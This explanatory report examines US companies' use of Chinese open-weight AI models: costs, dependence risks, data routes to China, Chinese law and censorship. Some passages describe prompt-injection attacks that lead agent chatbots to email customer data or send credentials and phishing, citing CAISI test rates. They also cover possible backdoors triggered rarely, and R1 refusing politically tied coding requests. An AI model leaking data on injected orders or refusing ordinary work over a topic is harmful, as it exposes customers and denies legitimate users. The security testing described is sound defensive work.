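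SpaceX, whose AI business competes with OpenAI and Anthropic, completed its $60 billion purchase of Anysphere on August 14 (Advisor Perspectives, *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition*, 2026). On November 30, ten days after the committees published their report, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that Cursor had become Grok Build. Smith (2026), in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*, described the product as substantially rebuilt as well as renamed. The committees' account of Composer 2 therefore describes a model from March and does not show what runs inside Grok Build now.

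### DoorDash's 25 model families

DoorDash's Andy Fang had mentioned a single Chinese model in his July post, Kimi K2.6, used in a code review system. The company later told the committees that its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and that it had authorized and deployed 25 Chinese model families in a "non-trivial" way.

The chairmen's letter to Airbnb named five developers, so if DoorDash's engineers had tried models from six, at least one was not on that list. If six is close to the true number, DoorDash probably counted several families for each developer to reach 25, perhaps by treating successive generations of Qwen separately. A family can contain many models of different sizes, so the number of individual models may well be higher than 25.

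DoorDash defined "non-trivial" as at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs, which cover running a model and delivering its answers to other software. The threshold reasonably excludes brief trials, such as an engineer downloading a model and testing it on a few examples. But spending is a poor measure of several things the committees wanted to know.

A model could handle a large amount of customer data and still stay below the $5,000 threshold. Anysphere charges customers $0.50 for every million tokens (fragments of words) that Composer 2 reads, so $5,000 covers ten billion tokens. If a customer's message and the accompanying instructions came to 200 tokens, that would be enough to read 50 million messages, not counting the charge for replies. DoorDash's actual costs are surely different.

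Conversely, a large model on a rented server may run up $5,000 in costs while doing very little, because the server costs money even when idle. So the figure of 25 doesn't show how many requests the models handled, how sensitive the material was, or whether customers ever interacted with them. Bot Mutiny's account also gives no period for the $5,000, which could be a monthly cost or the total to date.

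The 25 families together must have cost at least $125,000 to run, and the true figure could be many times larger.

Smalley listed the three companies' uses together as customer assistance, coding projects and taking inventory. Airbnb uses Chinese models for customer assistance, while Anysphere and DoorDash both use them for coding. Taking inventory presumably refers to DoorDash, since neither of the other companies holds much stock.

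### How long a replacement would take

DoorDash estimated it would need up to six months to replace one Chinese model it had embedded in a larger system. It could move most of its other uses to different models almost immediately.

In DoorDash's code review system, engineers could in principle hand Kimi's share of the work to another model and rerun their tests. An embedded model is harder to replace because engineers have built other parts of the system around its particular answers. They may have fine-tuned it, written instructions that suit its quirks, or set later steps to expect its output in a certain form. Even an equally capable replacement can therefore break the system.

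These are DoorDash's own estimates, and the company had reasons to guess either low or high. A short replacement time makes its reliance on China look modest, while a long one supports the case against a sudden ban. The estimates cover only engineering time, not whether the substitute would cost more or work as well.

The chairmen wrote in their foreword that replacing adapted models "can take months of work." DoorDash's answer supports this for one model but contradicts it for most of the others. On this evidence, the comparison with Huawei's equipment, which crews had to remove from towers, applies to only a small part of DoorDash's use of Chinese models.

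Replacing a Chinese model would be harder for Anysphere than for DoorDash in most of its uses. Anysphere's training changed Kimi's own weights, so the company could not simply transfer its improvements to an American model. It could reuse its data, coding tasks and methods, but it would have to repeat the training, which by Robinson's figure took about three-quarters of the computing power used for Composer 2.

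### Why spending does not reveal use

Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they paid nothing to the Chinese developers and had no contracts with them, IANS reported. This is ordinary for open-weight models, which are free to download, so companies pay only whoever supplies the servers. Airbnb pays service providers in the United States, and a charge for computing time looks much the same whether the server is running Qwen or an American model.

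Adding up payments to Chinese developers would understate American reliance on Chinese AI. Airbnb pays these developers nothing, even though Qwen handles about 330,000 exchanges and summaries there every day. DoorDash, which uses 25 model families, also pays them nothing. Running the models in the United States reduces the risk to customers' data, as the committees acknowledged, but it also avoids the invoices that API access to a Chinese developer's own servers would normally produce.

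Counting downloads would help only a little, because a company can download a model once and run it for years, even if the developer later changes the terms for newer versions. The remaining option is to ask the companies, which is how the committees got their figures. Even then, a company that had received a formal letter from Congress gave a number qualified by a cost threshold.

The statement about payments covers Airbnb and DoorDash but not Anysphere. Moonshot referred to a commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, so some of Anysphere's money could have reached Moonshot through Fireworks. However, Moonshot did not mention any payment, and the partnership might have involved none.

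### No accusation of lawbreaking

Bot Mutiny read roughly the first 20 of the report's 50 pages and found no allegation that Airbnb, Anysphere or DoorDash had broken a law. IANS and Smalley, who also covered the recommendations, reported no such allegation either. The committees' allegations of wrongdoing were against the Chinese developers.

They came closest to criticizing the conduct of one of the three companies when they wrote that the origin of Composer 2 "became public only after an independent developer identified the underlying model." They proposed a provenance standard and an AI bill of materials in response, which suggests that they saw a gap in the rules rather than a violation of them.

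The committees also found Chinese military procurement documents that called for Chinese AI models. One, a July tender for a cyber training facility, required DeepSeek, and another project called for models from four Chinese developers. The committees noted that major American companies were using some of the same model families. Anyone can download these models, so the overlap is not evidence of dealings between those companies and the Chinese military.

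## Why companies choose Chinese models and how dependence could follow

In their July letter to DoorDash, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, the chairmen gave four reasons why an American company might pick a Chinese model: it performs competitively, costs less, is easier to customize, and offers an alternative to the few developers that sell access to private models. A company that builds on a closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic needs that developer's servers for every answer, and the developer can raise its prices or retire the model. Some businesses therefore adopt Chinese models partly to avoid depending on these developers, but the committees expect them to become dependent on the Chinese models instead.

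### What the same work costs

In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 both scored 47 on a capability index from Artificial Analysis, an independent company that tests models. Kimi cost $1.20 per million tokens and GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. These are blended prices, which assume that a model reads three tokens for every one it writes.

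Suppose a travel company has the same workload as Airbnb, with 80,000 assistant exchanges and 250,000 summaries a day. Assume that each exchange takes 1,000 tokens and each summary 4,000, including the record that the model has to read. A 30-day month would then cost:

| Work | Tokens a month | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 million exchanges | 2.4 billion | $2,880 | $11,544 |
| 7.5 million summaries | 30 billion | $36,000 | $144,300 |
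| Total | 32.4 billion | $38,880 | $155,844 |

Choosing Kimi saves the company about $117,000 a month, or $1.4 million a year. Nearly all of the savings come from the summaries. Using Kimi only for the assistant would save less than $9,000 a month, which is not much for a business with millions of customer conversations.

The token counts are assumptions, but the price difference is fourfold whatever the counts, as long as both models use the same number of tokens. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and *State of AI* (2026), a study of traffic on the model marketplace OpenRouter, counts this reasoning as part of a model's output. If Kimi needed twice as many tokens as GPT-5.2 to do the same job, it would cost half as much as GPT-5.2 rather than a quarter as much.

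Both developers have since released newer models, and the discount now varies widely depending on which models are compared. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reported in September that the best open-weight model cost 60 percent as much as the top closed model, which scored three points higher on the same company's index. Mozilla also found an open-weight model that cost 30 percent as much as Anthropic's Fable 5 and scored two points lower.

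Some sources report much larger discounts. ciw.news' *US startups adopt Chinese AI models for performance and cost gains* reports a price difference of 10 to 40 times, but it compares Chinese models priced under $0.50 per million tokens with American models priced at $3 to $15, without matching them for ability. MiniMax advertised its M2 model at 8 percent of the price of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to The Wire China's *Cheap and Open Source Chinese AI Models Are Taking Off* (2025). The two models scored similarly on several tests, though MiniMax had an incentive to choose a flattering comparison.

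Customer service tasks, such as changing a guest's booking, also need little of what closed models still do best. Mozilla found that closed models lead most clearly in expert professional work and in very long documents. In a test with several facts hidden in a text of a million tokens, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89 percent of the facts and DeepSeek's V4-Pro found 41 percent.

### What self-hosting adds to the bill

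The prices above are for models that someone else runs. A company that hosts a model itself pays no charge per token, but it pays for servers, even when they are idle, and for the staff who maintain them.

In the example, self-hosting would be cheaper than GPT-5.2 if servers and staff together cost less than about $156,000 a month, which is plausible at that volume. For the assistant alone, the limit would be $11,544 a month, and employing one experienced engineer could easily cost more than that. Self-hosting therefore suits companies that have a great deal of text to process or other reasons to keep it on their own systems.

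The choice of model affects hardware costs. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion weights, far too many for a single chip. According to Mozilla, the best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top of the index, and the best that fits on one graphics chip scored 23 points below. A smaller model may still be enough for a narrow job. The commission cites researchers at Nvidia, which sells chips for both small and large models. They estimated that small models cost a tenth to a thirtieth as much as the largest ones, and argued that small models could do most routine tasks.

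Open-weight models have other drawbacks that are harder to see in advance. Mozilla and the research firm SlashData asked 1,411 developers what made these models difficult to use. Computing costs came first, at 27 percent, followed by security and compliance (26 percent), maintenance (24 percent) and complex deployment (23 percent). Developers who had given up on open models complained more about operational problems than those who still used them, but no more about cost. Open models also reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Mozilla campaigns for open technology, so it had little reason to exaggerate these problems.

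A company can avoid much of this work by paying an inference provider, which spreads the cost of servers and specialists over many customers.

### What the adoption figures measure

OpenRouter passes developers' requests to many companies' models. In its data, Chinese open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 1.2 percent to a peak of nearly 30 percent, and averaged 13 percent over 2025, according to ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*. The article's headline applies the peak to global usage. A widely repeated estimate based on OpenRouter's numbers does the same, with Chinese models rising from 1 percent to 30 percent of global AI workloads between late 2024 and the end of 2025.

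This share covers only one marketplace. OpenRouter cannot count requests sent directly to OpenAI or Google, or models that companies run on their own servers, so Airbnb's 330,000 daily exchanges and summaries are probably missing. The study also classifies models by where their developers are, counting Taiwan and Hong Kong as Chinese, which does not show where the customers are.

Chinese models have gained more ground on OpenRouter since then. Mozilla reported that seven of the ten models with the most traffic in August 2026 were Chinese open-weight models. The top three in October were all Chinese, according to *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. OpenRouter makes it easy to compare prices, though, so it probably attracts the developers who care most about price.

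The committees used a different number in their November report, writing that Chinese models had accounted for 41 percent of downloads over the preceding year on the main repository for open models, according to Bot Mutiny. That repository is Hugging Face, where developers publish and download models. daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* gives the same percentage for February 2025 to February 2026, against 36.5 percent for American models, and attributes it to Hugging Face's spring report. If the committees used that report, their "preceding year" had ended nine months before they published.

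Hugging Face (2026) described its analysis as mainly a study of community activity on the site. The site's users live all over the world, and many are students, researchers and hobbyists. Download counts can also overstate use, because an automated system may fetch the same file thousands of times.

Most downloads are of models much smaller than those that worry the committees. Models with fewer than a billion weights accounted for 83 percent of all downloads in Hugging Face's history, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion weights.

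RAND (2026) estimated that American models received about 93 percent of visits to the world's main chatbot websites in August 2025. But Lambert and Brand (2026) found in *The ATOM Report* that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads by the same month. These results are compatible because the public mostly visited American chatbots, while developers were increasingly downloading Chinese models to build with.

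The most direct estimate of American companies' use of Chinese models is a venture capitalist's guess. A partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz estimated that about 80 percent of the companies that pitch to the firm and use open-source AI were using Chinese models, as a column in the Taipei Times (2026) correctly reported. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission left out the open-source condition and wrote that 80 percent of US startups used Chinese base models, which is a large overstatement because most startups don't use open models at all. ciw.news puts the corresponding share at 16 to 24 percent of American AI startups. Even that figure covers young AI companies looking for investment, so it is little guide to use by banks, hospitals or manufacturers.

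None of the figures here measures the share of American companies that use Chinese models. The committees acknowledged in their first finding that much of this use is hard to track. Their case studies show that some large companies rely heavily on the models, and the other figures make it likely that many more do.

### The American alternatives

The committees investigated whether American companies had to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). They concluded that the United States had no open-weight model that could compete on both price and performance. In the latest independent ranking they reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

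The shortage of American open models is in quality, not number. Using data from the research group Epoch AI, the commission counted 622 American open models and 337 Chinese ones by the end of 2025. But China's total had grown from only 32 in 2022, and several of its models were near the top of the field.

The ranking in the November report was soon out of date. On December 1, Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters. Two days later, Raschka (2026) compared Ergo with its rivals in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. For each model, he looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time.

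| Model | Score | Days since a closed model reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (closed, American) | 368 | Current leader |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open-weight, Chinese) | 337 | 93 |
| Amazon Ergo (open-weight, American) | 323 | 177 |

By this measure, the best American open-weight model is about three months behind the best Chinese one. Even with that gap, a company that wanted to avoid Chinese models in December 2026 could get an American open-weight model about as capable as the best closed model from six months earlier, which should be plenty for customer service.

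Other options besides Ergo include Inkling 2 Small, which the startup Thinking Machines released in November, and Nemotron 4 Super, which Nvidia announced on the same day as Ergo. Lambert (2026), in *Podcast #21*, called Ergo the best showing by an American open-weight model in some time. He also said that Amazon's chief executive had told investors that customers wanted a good open model they could control and worried about long-term dependence on China. If so, some businesses already share the committees' concern.

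It is less certain that American companies will keep releasing such models. In July, Amazon had cut the team behind its earlier models, and Lambert's co-host, Florian Brand, said nobody had expected Ergo. Ergo's license requires some commercial users to share revenue with Amazon. Lambert thought a crucial question was whether this arrangement would earn developers enough money to continue. The committees' proposal for a national open-weight program partly addresses that uncertainty.

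### How cheap models could lead to dependence

In the foreword to the House Homeland Security Committee's November report, the chairmen argue that the Chinese state directs and supports the development of open-weight models. They say this support lets developers attract foreign companies with low prices, and that once those companies have built the models into their products, the developers or the Chinese government can change the terms. The evidence is much stronger for some steps in this argument than for others.

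The foreword quotes a policy instruction from China's State Council, its cabinet, to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence." It also quotes researchers at a state academy who described combining "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding." The researchers' description is much closer to what the committees fear, but it does not prove that officials adopted the strategy.

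According to the chairmen, leading Chinese developers are running at a heavy loss, supported by state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing. The commission reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' power bills by as much as half, and that the government also subsidizes customers' use of models. But MERICS's *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* found that state support went mainly to chips and to the software frameworks used to build AI, and much less of it directly to models.

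How these subsidies affect an American company depends on where the model runs. Cheap electricity in Guizhou can lower the price of API access to servers there. It doesn't lower Airbnb's costs, because Airbnb's providers run Qwen in the United States and pay American power bills. Airbnb benefits because Alibaba paid to train the model and gives the weights away.

State support is only one possible reason for the low prices of Chinese models. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Smalley that China was using "state policy and capital" to kill competition. The Wire China reported that some analysts saw a deliberate attempt to undercut foreign rivals, but that prices also reflected conditions in China. The commission notes that customers there are less willing to pay for software.

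Developers also have a commercial reason to give weights away. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it lacked the computing capacity to meet demand. Krywko (2026) explained in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights would let other companies run the model on their own machines, which would spread it much further than Moonshot could. A developer short of chips might publish its weights without any instruction from Beijing.

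Companies have adopted Chinese models, but adoption alone does not make them dependent. They might become dependent through what the academics call "ecosystem binding." By the end of 2025, developers had published more than 100,000 adapted versions of Qwen on Hugging Face. Each one makes Qwen a little more convenient for the next user, who may find a version already adapted to a similar job. Engineers also get used to a model and build their tools around it.

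The chairmen wrote that new licenses require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing had reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. On August 16, DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, which Mozilla called the first list-price increase for an open model.

These changes do not show that a plan to trap foreign customers is under way. Developers that lose money eventually have to charge someone, and Stanford HAI was unsure whether Chinese developers' business strategies would work in the long run. Ergo's license shows that an American company can impose similar terms for ordinary commercial reasons.

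Restrictions by the Chinese government would be more serious. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) uses a model of incentives to forecast gradual restrictions from about late 2028, such as delayed releases abroad or limited access to the most capable models. The Indian think tank expects China to change course once its domestic industry has consolidated, foreign users are locked in, and models are so interchangeable that giving them away brings little further benefit. The Taipei Times column argued that abandoning openness could hurt China more than continuing it, because China would lose the influence it had gained.

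### What a Chinese developer could take away

If Alibaba stopped publishing Qwen, Airbnb's assistant would still work, because Alibaba cannot recall the weights it has already released. A price rise would also have limited effect, because a customer of DeepSeek's own service could move to another company that hosts the same weights, provided the license allows it.

A developer can withhold later versions of a model, and companies stuck with the old one would gradually fall further behind. By Raschka's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed frontier when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and 93 days behind on December 3, because the model stayed the same as time passed. A company in this position would also have to fix any newly discovered flaws itself.

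How much this matters depends on the task. A model that summarizes support calls well today will do so equally well in two years. A coding tool competes on the quality of its model, so the loss would affect its maker much sooner, although Anysphere built two successive products from the same version of Kimi.

The alternatives also limit how much a Chinese developer could demand. In the earlier example, a company facing a steep new license fee could switch to GPT-5.2 for about $117,000 a month more, plus the cost of switching, so it would have no reason to pay Moonshot more than that. The limit could be lower still if the company switched to an American open-weight model. The dependence argument is therefore strongest if cheap Chinese models first drive American open-weight developers out of the market, and much weaker if companies like Amazon keep releasing models.

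### How far the Huawei comparison holds

The chairmen's comparison included the Chinese drone maker DJI as well as Huawei and ZTE. Federal agencies, police departments, farmers, builders and utilities had bought DJI's cheap drones before the government restricted new foreign-made models and components in December 2025. As with the telecom equipment, each buyer had separately made a sensible choice.

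The $5 billion program to replace Huawei and ZTE equipment is a poor guide to what replacing Chinese models would cost. That program replaced physical equipment, whereas a replacement for Qwen can be a free download. Most of the expense is engineers' time, which DoorDash put at up to six months in its hardest case.

The chairmen thought software made the problem worse, because a renamed model is harder to find than a radio on a tower. They have a point, because the first users of Composer 2 could not have planned to replace a model they didn't know they were using, while DoorDash could estimate its replacement times because it knew which models it was running.

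The comparison with rural carriers may fit smaller organizations better than the three companies in the inquiry. Montgomery expected companies and utilities to choose a lower initial cost over security, much as those carriers had. A small utility that buys software containing a Chinese model may have neither the engineers to replace the model nor a supplier willing to do it.

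## Whether customer data can reach China

In April Moolenaar also warned that Chinese companies might pass American customers' data to their government, though by November the committees worried most about dependence. Whether the companies could do this depends mostly on whose computers the data passes through.

### One message, three routes

If a hotel chain's chatbot uses a DeepSeek model, the chain will probably send the model much more than a guest types. *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks* (Fedasiuk, 2026) explains that each request carries the user's question, relevant background data and often the earlier conversation. A single request to DeepSeek's V3 model can hold up to 100,000 words. When a guest writes that her flight is late and gives her name, phone number and booking code, her booking record and a complaint she made last month may be sent with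 the message.

| Route | Who can read or store the text, besides the hotel chain | Which authorities could demand it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's API | DeepSeek and its service providers | Chinese authorities from DeepSeek, American ones from the chain |
| American inference provider | The provider and any subcontractors | American authorities, from the chain or the provider |
| Self-hosting | Nobody if the chain owns the servers, possibly a cloud company if it rents them | American authorities, from the chain or the cloud company |

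If the chain uses DeepSeek's API, the guest is unlikely to learn what happens to her message. DeepSeek (2026) says in its privacy policy that it collects, processes and stores personal data in China. It keeps what users type for as long as they have an account, and it may share data with public authorities when it believes in good faith that certain purposes require it. But the policy covers only people who use DeepSeek's own apps and website. Businesses that build on the API are left to explain their own practices to their customers.

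The hotel chain gets few promises either. Under DeepSeek's *DSeek Open Platform Terms of Service* (2026), which happened to take effect on the day of the first committee letters, the chain must tell guests how it handles their data and have a legal basis, such as consent, for passing it on. The terms don't require DeepSeek to delete the guests' messages or bar it from training on them. DeepSeek keeps records of suspected illegal conduct and reports them to the authorities. Chinese law governs the contract, and DeepSeek accepts no liability if hacking or government action leads to the disclosure of data. The terms that DeepSeek (2025) had published 15 months earlier did not exclude liability for such disclosures.

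Outsiders may also get the text. Christakis writes in *DeepSeek and the China data question* that in January 2025 the security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open, with more than a million lines of chat histories and secret access keys.

A company can also use a Chinese API without knowing it. If the hotel chain buys its chatbot from a software vendor, the vendor may be sending the messages to servers in China to save money. Fedasiuk says this is common and growing among startups, though he gives no figures. He wants the Federal Trade Commission to make AI providers disclose where they process and store data.

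If the chain uses an American inference provider instead, the contract between them determines whether the provider may keep the messages or train on them. The provider may also rent servers from other companies, perhaps in other countries, so its nationality alone does not determine where the messages go. This seems to be why the chairmen asked Anysphere for its contracts with every host and subcontractor that could see customers' code.

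If the chain hosts the model itself, it doesn't have to trust any AI provider with its guests' messages. Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, concludes that self-hosting stops data from flowing to China and removes its exposure to Chinese laws that compel disclosure.

### What Chinese law requires

In their letter to Airbnb, the chairmen cited two Chinese laws to show that a company such as Alibaba could not resist a government demand for data. The more important is the National Intelligence Law of 2017. They wrote that under its Article 7, companies must "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work," but they left out that organizations and citizens owe this help "in accordance with the law," as the translation of the *PRC National Intelligence Law* (2017) puts it. Organizations and citizens must also keep the secrets of intelligence work. According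 to China Justice Observer's summary, the law lets intelligence agencies require the "necessary support" from them.

Lawyers disagree about how far these duties go, and much of the argument has been about Huawei. In May 2018, the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun gave Huawei an opinion that no law empowered the government to make the company put backdoors in its networks. The international firm Clifford Chance called this "a sound analysis" but said it was not authorized to advise on Chinese law. The Financial Times' *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?* reported that other lawyers doubted the opinion, partly because nobody had tested the law on this point. Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* questioned the advice's independence because Zhong Lun's managing partner was also a deputy Party secretary.

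Commentators also dispute whether the law is only defensive, meant to protect China against foreign spies. Murray Scot Tanner argued in Lawfare that it goes much further. The law's definition of intelligence work includes collecting information at home or abroad to protect almost any national interest, including economic prosperity. The authorities may detain people who "obstruct" this work, and the law does not say whether merely failing to help counts as obstruction. The Diplomat (2019) also rejected the defensive reading. According to *Huawei and the ambiguity of China's intelligence and counter-espionage laws* in The Strategist, the duty to help applies "regardless of geographic boundaries" and appears in several state security laws.

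The qualification "in accordance with the law" could protect a company if Chinese courts enforced it against the intelligence services. The chairmen doubted that any company could resist them in practice, and the untested legal opinions give little reason to think otherwise.

Critics feared that Beijing would order Huawei to tamper with equipment in other countries. That would also be harder than getting the hotel guest's message. If the hotel chain uses DeepSeek's API, the message is already on a Chinese company's servers in China, and an official need only ask for a copy. An opinion about backdoors would do little to help DeepSeek refuse.

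The second law is the Cybersecurity Law, which the chairmen cited because it requires companies to give public security authorities "technical support and assistance." It is more closely tied to territory than the first, and lawyers at Cleary Gottlieb wrote that this territory is generally thought to exclude Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan. New America's *Beyond the Worst-Case Assumptions on China’s Cybersecurity Law* described a lively debate within China over how to interpret the law's main provisions.

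A Chinese developer that served American customers from Singapore, for example, might therefore have a better argument against a demand under the Cybersecurity Law than against one under Article 7, which applies to organizations rather than networks. This may be why the chairmen asked Airbnb where each server was and whether each company in the chain was subject to Chinese law.

The public does not know how often Chinese authorities request data from AI developers. Article 7 requires secrecy, so the absence of published cases is weak evidence that officials don't make such requests. Christakis found that DeepSeek had told European regulators nothing about possible government access.

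If Qwen runs on American servers and Alibaba receives no copy of customers' messages, Alibaba would have nothing to hand over under a Chinese order. Beijing would instead have to order the company to build something harmful into the model's weights, which raises the same question about backdoors that was disputed in Huawei's case.

### Moolenaar's warning and Chesky's reply

In the statement that the House Select Committee on China published on April 29, Moolenaar said that Chinese AI companies "could turn over data they collect from Airbnb and Anysphere" if their government asked. Chinese law makes such a handover plausible, but Moolenaar offered no evidence for his assumption that the Chinese companies were collecting the data. He was more careful in the letter he signed the same day, where he tied the danger to API access and asked Airbnb whether it used an API at all.

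Brian Chesky replied on May 20, the deadline for Airbnb's in-person briefing. He said that lawmakers were "misunderstanding" the technology, and that Airbnb used several open models, some of them American, but was not a customer of Alibaba or any other Chinese company. "We are not providing data to any Chinese companies," he told Bloomberg. He also said that an open-source model "does not have access to data," according to Lung in *Airbnb's Chesky says US 'misunderstanding' use of Chinese open-source AI models*.

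That last remark is wrong if taken literally, because Qwen has to process a guest's message to answer it and presumably needs booking details for some requests. Chesky evidently meant that Alibaba has no access to the data, which is a much more defensible claim. But a model with access to data can mishandle it even if its developer never sees any.

The November report largely supported Chesky on the main point, since Airbnb's Qwen models ran on American servers. According to IANS, the committees accepted that such hosting "substantially reduces" the risk of customer data going directly to China. They relied on what Airbnb told them, and neither IANS nor Bot Mutiny mentions an independent inspection of the company's systems. Still, lying to congressional staff would have put Airbnb at serious legal risk.

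There is less evidence about the other two companies. Moonshot said in March that Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks AI, an American inference provider, so Moonshot probably didn't routinely receive programmers' code. But the published accounts of the report don't describe what Anysphere's contracts allow. DoorDash said it had paid no Chinese developer. Since developers normally charge for API access, DoorDash probably ran its Chinese models on its own servers or other companies', though it could also have used a free API trial.

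### How data could still leave

The committees were right to write "substantially reduces" rather than "eliminates," because a self-hosted model can still contribute to a leak. Its weights are only numbers, though, and cannot send anything by themselves. A program on the hotel chain's server uses them to produce a reply to the guest's message, and another program would have to send the message anywhere else.

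That program might arrive with the model, because some models come with extra code that a server runs when it loads them. That code can do anything the server permits, including sending files to outsiders. The security firm HiddenLayer noted that the official setup for DeepSeek's R1 model required users to switch on a setting that allows such code to run. Christakis reports that another firm, Protect AI, found no vulnerabilities in the official R1 weights but did find versions altered by other people that could run any code when loaded. By April 2025, Protect AI had flagged 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face, according to Fedasiuk. This count isn't limited to Chinese models, and a suspicious file is not necessarily malicious.

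A careful company can deal with much of this risk. Its programmers can read the code that comes with a model, though not its weights, and check that a downloaded file matches the developer's original.

The danger is harder to control when the model works as an agent, meaning it can use tools such as email, a web browser or a customer database. If the hotel's chatbot can look up bookings and send emails, a criminal could pose as a guest and tell it to email the last hundred bookings to an outside address. If the model treats this as a legitimate order, the hotel's own software sends the data out.

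CAISI, the government's model-testing body, tried attacks of this kind in simulated environments. It ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines, so it was testing the models, not DeepSeek's servers. Even the most resistant DeepSeek model, R1-0528, tried to send users' login credentials to the attacker in 37 percent of cases, compared with an average of 4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4. Attackers got another DeepSeek model, V3.1, to send phishing emails in 48 percent of tests, but never got GPT-5 to do so.

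These differences are large, but they come from simulations with DeepSeek models released in 2025. They don't show how Airbnb's customized Qwen or a recent Kimi model would behave. The American models also failed occasionally. An attacker would not need any link to DeepSeek or the Chinese state. Chinese intelligence could try the same method, though, and CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argued that wide use of Chinese models gives it more to attack "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger."

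A company's exposure depends on what it lets the model do. A model that only summarizes support calls doesn't need email or internet access. An assistant that changes bookings needs more access, and a coding agent that can run commands needs more still. A company can block its servers from contacting unapproved addresses, which helps with a model from any country. This restriction won't stop a leak through an approved channel, such as a hotel chatbot's email tool.

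Even if a developer trained its model to leak data, the model would need a tool or a carelessly written program to send the data out.

Neither IANS nor Bot Mutiny reports that the committees found a case of customer data reaching China through downloaded weights, and Christakis and Fedasiuk describe none either, though the committees' classified annex could contain one. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, argued in May that people would notice if something were wrong with open-source software. His argument is reasonable for a popular model that regularly contacted a Chinese server, since engineers can watch the traffic leaving their machines. It is less convincing for a leak that happens only once, after a rare trigger, through an approved tool.

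The documented problems, including the open database, involve DeepSeek's own service. In South Korea, DeepSeek suspended its service after the privacy regulator intervened and blocked transfers of data to another Chinese company, Beijing Volcano Engine Technology. In April 2025, the House Select Committee on China concluded that DeepSeek was funneling Americans' data to China. A company that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own servers avoids all three problems.

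## Censorship, weak safeguards and insecure code

A company that runs Qwen on American servers keeps its customers' messages away from Alibaba, but it still uses the model as Alibaba trained it. In April the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China told Airbnb that Chinese models censor information, comply easily with harmful requests, and write less secure code when a prompt touches on certain political subjects. They also asked whether anyone had checked the weights for backdoors.

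These concerns require different kinds of evidence. Anyone can measure political bias by asking a model questions. Weak safeguards and insecure code can result from rushed training, without any ill intent, whereas a developer deliberately inserts and hides a backdoor. The letter moved quickly between these concerns and claimed that Qwen shared "identical structural vulnerabilities" with DeepSeek's models.

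### What China's content rules leave in the weights

China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI require services to "adhere to core socialist values." They forbid content that could incite subversion, endanger national security or undermine national unity, and require providers to explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities, according to CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The country's internet regulator must approve every generative AI service available in China, as Booz Allen's *What’s in America’s Code?* (2026) points out.

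A developer can comply by filtering out forbidden answers in its own app or by training the model not to give them. An American company that downloads the weights gets the effects of that training but not the filter, which stays on the developer's servers.

CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, found that at least some of DeepSeek's censorship is in the model's weights. Its researchers ran the weights of DeepSeek-R1 without any of DeepSeek's own software and asked for code for various organizations. When the request mentioned Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned, R1 refused 45 percent of the time, while Western models almost always wrote the code. In the reasoning that R1 writes out before it answers, it sometimes noted that the group was sensitive and drafted a detailed plan with snippets of code, then replied only that it couldn't assist.

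Government testers have measured the bias more broadly. In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as American models did. How much bias a user meets depends heavily on language, though. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking two months later, the model agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points in Chinese, which put it level with the most censored DeepSeek model. In English it agreed with 7 percent, and in Spanish and Arabic with very few. (CAISI had enlarged its set of questions in between, so these percentages don't compare directly with the September results.)

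Booz Allen, a consulting firm that does a great deal of work for the US government, tested models on tasks closer to an official's daily work. It wrote 20 requests for mock government tools, most of them in matched pairs, such as a detector for Chinese state hackers and the same detector for Russian ones. If a model refuses only the Chinese version, the reason is the subject rather than government work in general. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code? (Technical Appendix)* reports that the Chinese models wrote the Russian version and refused the Chinese one "in all cases." That can't be literally right, because no model's average refusal rate in the firm's own chart is above 80 percent. The pattern is probably real but less uniform than the text suggests.

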